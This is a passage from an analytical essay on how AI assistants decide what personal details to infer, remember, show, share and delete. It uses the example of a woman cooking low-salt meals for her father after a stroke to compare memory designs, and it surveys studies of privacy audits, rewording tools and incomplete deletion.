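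*Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act unprompted, suggests matching the question to what the assistant doesn't know. If its guess relies on what most people want, it can ask about her general preference, such as whether she usually wants low-salt food. If it already knows that, it can ask about the occasion, such as whether her father is coming on Friday. She can answer either question without talking about the stroke. When someone has no settled preference, the assistant could vary its choices or take the option that is easiest to undo. Users could also set an "asking budget".

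The argument against asking is that it gives the work back to the user. Shao and colleagues designed Coco to learn from what people do so that it wouldn't have to keep asking for context or feedback. One participant who tried Gumbo, the assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built, wanted it to ask when it was unsure, but acknowledged that some of the assumptions it made without asking had led to useful suggestions.

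### Using an inference once or keeping it

If the assistant discards its guess after each conversation, the woman has to type "low-salt" every time. That is little trouble for a recipe, but repeating such details becomes a burden for people with complicated lives. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, criticises how companies market memory but grants that a mother with two children and a business gets real relief from not having to explain herself every time.

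Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues objected to inferences being kept after the task they were useful for. An assistant could avoid keeping many such inferences by saving only what comes up repeatedly. In the example, it would save the preference for low-salt recipes but not the stroke, which would suit her. But the same rule would fail to save a nut allergy that somebody mentions only once.

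Users can also stop an assistant from creating notes by using ChatGPT's temporary chats or Claude's incognito chats. These work best when the user can tell in advance that a conversation will be private, but the stroke came up in the middle of a chat about soup. OpenAI warns that if the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary one that ChatGPT may draw on.

Another option is to have software decide what to keep. General User Models, the system behind Gumbo, include an audit module that checks each observation before the system draws conclusions from it. The module looks up what the system has learned about the user's privacy habits, and a language model then answers five questions:

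1. Is the user disclosing anything new?
2. What type of data is it?
3. Whom is it about?
4. Who would receive it?
5. Should the system receive it?

In one example from Shaikh and colleagues, a professor types a banking password. The system has observed that he discusses money only with his spouse, so the module blocks the observation of the password.

In the email test, participants flagged 7 of the full system's 180 statements (4%) as violating their privacy. Five of the seven came from two people, one of whom was surprised that the system named friends. The test didn't include a version without the module, so this rate doesn't show how much the module helped. In the test with screenshots, one participant was uncomfortable that the system had saved inferences on sensitive topics. The module had allowed this on the grounds that the participant had already discussed those topics with others.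 The participant wanted the module to apply a stricter standard than people's own behaviour implies, and wanted to be able to inspect its decisions.

The same problem could arise with the stroke. If the woman has emailed her sister about it, the module may infer that she doesn't mind sharing that information. Its third question might show that the information is about her father, but the module learns its norms from her behaviour, not his.

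### How much to write down

Once the assistant decides to save something, it can choose between very different notes.

| Possible note | What it helps with | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Father had a stroke last year. User cooks low-salt food for him." | Recipes, and later questions about his care | Records her father's health |
| "Low salt when her father comes to lunch" | The right food on the right days | She has to mention the stroke again if it matters |
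| "Prefers low-salt food" | Most of the recipes she asks for | Wrong for her own meals |
| "May be at risk of a stroke" | Health advice, if true | A guess about her health that she never confirmed |

Recipe requests alone can't support the longer notes. *Know It, Act on It* (2026), a test of whether models act on people's preferences, makes a similar point in its instructions for writing test conversations. Someone who asks only for low-sugar recipes reveals that they watch their sugar intake. If they add that a doctor prescribed their mother metformin, a diabetes drug, they also reveal a family history of diabetes.

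If an assistant stores the user's full statement, it can reinterpret it later, while a short note may lose the reason behind a preference. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested how such notes affect answers to 20 questions in which the right choice depended on the user's values. It counted how often an answer told the user which option to take without explaining the trade-off. This happened in 0–3% of answers with a neutral note in memory and in 3–38% with a stored preference for short answers. A request in the question itself to keep things simple had a larger effect, at 15–55%, but people who type that request can tell why the answer is short. People with an old note in memory may not realise that it is the reason the explanation is missing.

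The second note in the table is probably the best. It leaves out the diagnosis but keeps the condition under which the preference applies, so it won't affect her Friday dinners.

### Rewording the question

Users can also reveal less in the first place. Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

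The researchers had GPT-4o write such rewordings, then used them to teach three smaller models to do the same. They trained one version of each model on about 87 examples and gave another version ten examples in its instructions. GPT-4o then compared the original and reworded versions of about 36 questions. It judged that the rewording attributed less to the user in 94.4% of cases for the trained version and in every case for the version given ten examples. Two of the researchers also judged that 87% and 91% of the rewordings, respectively, still led to a useful answer.

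The test had so few questions that 94.4% is about 34 out of 36. The judges also decided only which wording was less personal, so a rewording could be chosen and still reveal a lot. The test didn't measure whether ChatGPT would save fewer notes.

In the example, "My father had a stroke, so what can I cook him on Sunday?" could become "What are some good low-salt lunches for someone who has had a stroke?" The answer would be nearly as useful, and the note might never be written. But a dozen impersonal questions about low-salt food would still come from the same account, and a restaurant booking can't be made impersonal. The rewording model also has to read the original message. Dash and colleagues ran theirs on their institute's servers, but ordinary users would need either a computer that can run the model or another company they trust to run it.

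### Which tasks, and for how long

ChatGPT and Claude can both keep separate memories for separate projects. With ChatGPT's project-only memory, chats in a project can draw on each other but not on anything outside the project, and outside chats can't draw on them. This suits people who want to keep parts of their lives separate. One of Monteiro's participants would accept personalisation based on professional goals but wanted personal matters to stay private. Some people Zhang and colleagues interviewed in China wanted to switch between identities or choose which memories an assistant could use.

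The woman could create a project for Sunday lunches so that her Friday bookings start without the low-salt note. But her booking for her father's birthday dinner would also start without the note, unless she remembered to make it inside the project. Whether the note is relevant depends on who is eating, more than on whether she is cooking or booking a restaurant, and a condition in the note can capture that better than a project can.

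The note also shouldn't last forever. If her father dies in October, a permanent note could lead the assistant to suggest a low-salt Sunday lunch the week after the funeral. In General User Models, the note would fade once the requests stopped but wouldn't disappear. For transparency, Shaikh and colleagues' system keeps even statements it has no confidence in, but leaves them out of ordinary searches. Some of the interviewees in China wanted information deleted for good after a set time.

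How long an assistant should keep a note depends on how likely the fact is to change and how bad it would be to lose it. A note about an allergy should stay until the user removes it. The low-salt note could lapse after a few months without use, because the user would only have to repeat her request once.

### Where to keep the note, and who can read it

If the provider keeps the note on an ordinary server, the woman can read it on all her devices and won't lose it if she loses her phone, but the provider can read it too. The provider can't read the note if it stays on her own device or is encrypted so that only she can unlock it. Shaikh and colleagues strongly recommend running General User Models on the user's own computer or personal infrastructure, and a participant told them, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing."

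Remembered details can also reach recipients that are easier to overlook. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT may use details such as dietary preferences to word a web search for restaurants. This improves the results, but it can also send a search service a preference saved for home cooking. The restaurant needs even less information, so for the birthday dinner, the assistant can request one low-salt meal without revealing whom it is for or why.

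Some of Monteiro's participants wanted to approve every action or transfer of this kind. That would give them the most control, but Monteiro and colleagues warn that approving everything an agent does could become an untenable burden. As a compromise, the assistant could ask once for each kind of recipient and purpose. The woman could let it tell restaurants about dietary needs and nothing else, and it would then ask her only before sharing anything beyond that.

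### Seeing the evidence

The Reflective Layer, the software in Monteiro and colleagues' study, displays inferences as a graph that links each to its source messages, a dashboard sorted by category, and a list with the most sensitive first. If it showed the woman an inference that she might have high blood pressure, she could open the source messages, see only recipe requests and recognise the mistake. Participants used this evidence to work out whether the software had misread a message or made something up.

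The researchers propose letting people accept or reject a new inference before the assistant uses it. Later, people could correct it, keep it but restrict its use, or let it expire. Any transfer to another company would need their approval. The study tested how people reacted to seeing inferences, but not whether they would use these controls for months.

Some people may prefer not to see what an assistant has inferred about them. One Gumbo participant felt "validated" by a statement about stress, but another wanted to hide statements about their abilities, even true ones. A woman whose father has had a stroke may not want to find a guess about her own risk on a settings page.

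Zhang and colleagues suggest that new notes should wait in a "pending" state until the user approves, edits or rejects them. But users would have to make a lot of decisions, about 1,800 a year if the assistant proposed five notes a day. The researchers acknowledge that more control can cause mental strain and "privacy fatigue", and one of their interviewees had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it.

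Showing a note when the assistant uses it would take less effort, because users would have to review only the notes that affect their answers. If the Friday restaurants came with the explanation "because you prefer low-salt food", the woman could reply that this applies only to her father. ChatGPT can list sources below a reply, including saved notes and past chats, and let the user correct or delete some of them. OpenAI says the list may not include everything that shaped the reply.

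### Moving to another assistant

A user who switches assistants can take her stored information with her. To move to Claude, she can paste the prompt from Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* into her old assistant to request every stored memory and anything else it has learned from past conversations, in her own words where possible. She then gives the result to Claude. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to upload an entire chat history from ChatGPT or Claude.

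Export makes it easier to leave a provider, since the user doesn't have to start again. It can also transfer the old assistant's inferences, which the legal right to move one's data does not cover. But the inferences may arrive without the messages behind them. "May have high blood pressure" would then look like an ordinary fact, and the new assistant couldn't show the user that it came from a few soup recipes. Gaertner similarly notes that in Google's demonstration of its import tool, nobody had written the pasted text, which was labelled "a durable synthesis" of a person's memories. Software had compiled it from months of remarks.

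An export also creates a second copy at another company. If she later deletes the note from one assistant, the other still has it.

### Why deletion is hard

Suppose that in October the woman wants the assistant to forget her father's stroke. By then, the information may be in many places:

- her message in March and the assistant's reply
- the note made from them
- a summary that draws on the note
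- later replies that relied on any of these
- search indexes, logs and backups
- a model trained on the conversation

Under OpenAI's instructions, she has to delete both the saved note and the chat in which she first mentioned the stroke, then remove mentions of it from the summary, other chats, files and connected apps. The company may keep logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes the subject come up less often but doesn't delete the source. With Claude, she also has to delete the chat and the note separately. Anthropic says that in the older version, deleting a conversation also removed it from the summary.

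*Forget the Lineage* (2026) explains how copies of a stored detail multiply. In one experiment, memory software wrote 967 notes from 2,795 turns of conversation. Such software reads old notes when it writes new ones, so a detail can pass from one note to the next without a record of where it came from. Deleted text can also remain in unused parts of a database file. The commercial memory system Mem0 wrote the text of deleted notes into a history table.

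Asking an assistant to forget something isn't reliable either. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, told ChatGPT to forget a fact, and it reappeared in the next exchange. Microsoft's Copilot replied that it would not retain something but later referred to it, because it was still in the chat history. In Gemini, Ohrimenko deleted the messages that mentioned living in Paris, but later replies still revealed the location.

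Ohrimenko's solution is to record which messages the model had in its context window when it wrote each reply. Deleting a message m then means deleting everything in

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ written with m in the window

The definition is recursive because a reply can influence later replies, which can influence others. If the model reads the whole conversation every time, deleting the first message also deletes every later reply. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, gives the model only the most relevant earlier messages, so that fewer replies depend on each one.

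This removes what the model derived from the message, but not other things the user said. The woman may also have asked about cutlery for a weak hand, parking at a rehabilitation clinic and restaurants without steps. She doesn't mention a stroke in any of these messages, but together with the recipes they suggest one.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, measured how much such clues reveal. They wrote 456 secrets into long artificial conversations, with about eight clues to each secret, none of which revealed it alone. They tested five memory designs with four models. After each deletion, they asked a multiple-choice question about the secret in two ways. In one, the assistant had to search its own memory. In the other, the researchers gave the model all the surviving material related to the secret. These are the results for a memory that stores every message, using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

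| What the software deleted | Found through the assistant's own search | Found from all the surviving clues |
|---|---|---|
| The message stating the secret, and anything derived from it | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| The same, and the ten highest-ranked messages from a search | 22.6% | 60.1% |
| The same as the first row, and ten messages chosen by a language model | 10.3% | 44.3% |

The first column makes forgetting look much more successful than it was. After the most careful deletion, the assistant found only about a tenth of the secrets, but the remaining messages still revealed 44% of them. Across all the designs and models, the remaining messages revealed between 39% and 76%. Deleting the right five messages would have been enough for any secret, but the software searched for messages that resembled the request, so when asked to forget a stroke, it could miss a related question about parking.

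The researchers deliberately gave each secret many clues, so a remark that nothing else in the conversation supports should be easier to delete. But a parent's illness tends to come up in many ways over several months.

How much the woman should delete depends on her reason. If she doesn't want reminders, the assistant only needs to stop mentioning the stroke. If she is worried that somebody else might get into her account, she also has to delete the clues, which makes the assistant much less useful for Sunday lunches.

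Removing information from a trained model is even harder. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off. Deleting a note later doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, and Ohrimenko treats removing that as a separate problem.

### Three ways to combine the choices

An assistant can remember only what its user asks it to, show its inferences for review, or infer and store things silently.

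| Design | What happens in the example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remember only on request | The assistant saves the low-salt rule if she tells it to | She never asks and keeps repeating herself, or her note goes out of date |
| Infer and show for review | The assistant suggests "Low salt when your father comes to lunch?" and she accepts | She approves a wrong or overly detailed note without reading it |
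| Infer silently | The assistant concludes that she is on a diet and books low-salt restaurants on Fridays | She can't correct a mistake she doesn't notice, and the assistant may steer her by it |

Several of the interviewees in China wanted to decide for themselves what goes into memory, and one thought the model shouldn't refine people's notes at all. Leaving these decisions to users produces the fewest unwelcome surprises, but many people might get little from it. Of the 65 people whose ChatGPT notes Dash and colleagues studied, only 25 had ever asked for a change to memory, as far as the researchers could detect with their search terms. Under this design, the other 40 might have had no notes at all, though more of them would probably have asked if ChatGPT hadn't been saving things by itself. The provider would also still hold the chats, so this design limits only what the assistant carries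 forward.

Monteiro et al. and Zhang et al. both favour letting people review what an assistant infers. Monteiro et al. argue that review need not make the assistant less useful, because the inferences that bothered people were often wrong or unwanted anyway. Their argument is convincing for errors like the imaginary diet, but it applies less well to a note that is accurate, useful and sensitive, such as one about the stroke. It also depends on people reading what they approve.

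Shao and colleagues make the best practical case for silent inference, because Coco got better at timing its help without questioning its users and can learn on their own computers. Company executives have promoted a much broader version. Gaertner quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI on systems that "get to know you over your life", and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft on an assistant that remembers "who you are". Neither was arguing for hiding inferences from users, and ChatGPT lets people see at least a summary. But Coco's results don't support such a broad ambition, because people can see and dismiss a badly timed suggestion, while the woman may never find out why her Friday restaurants are bland.

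Her father has no say in any of the three designs. If his daughter can review the notes, she controls what is kept, and she may see no harm in keeping a record of his stroke. A note that records only when to cook with less salt protects him better, because it never mentions his illness and so doesn't rely on her to remove it.
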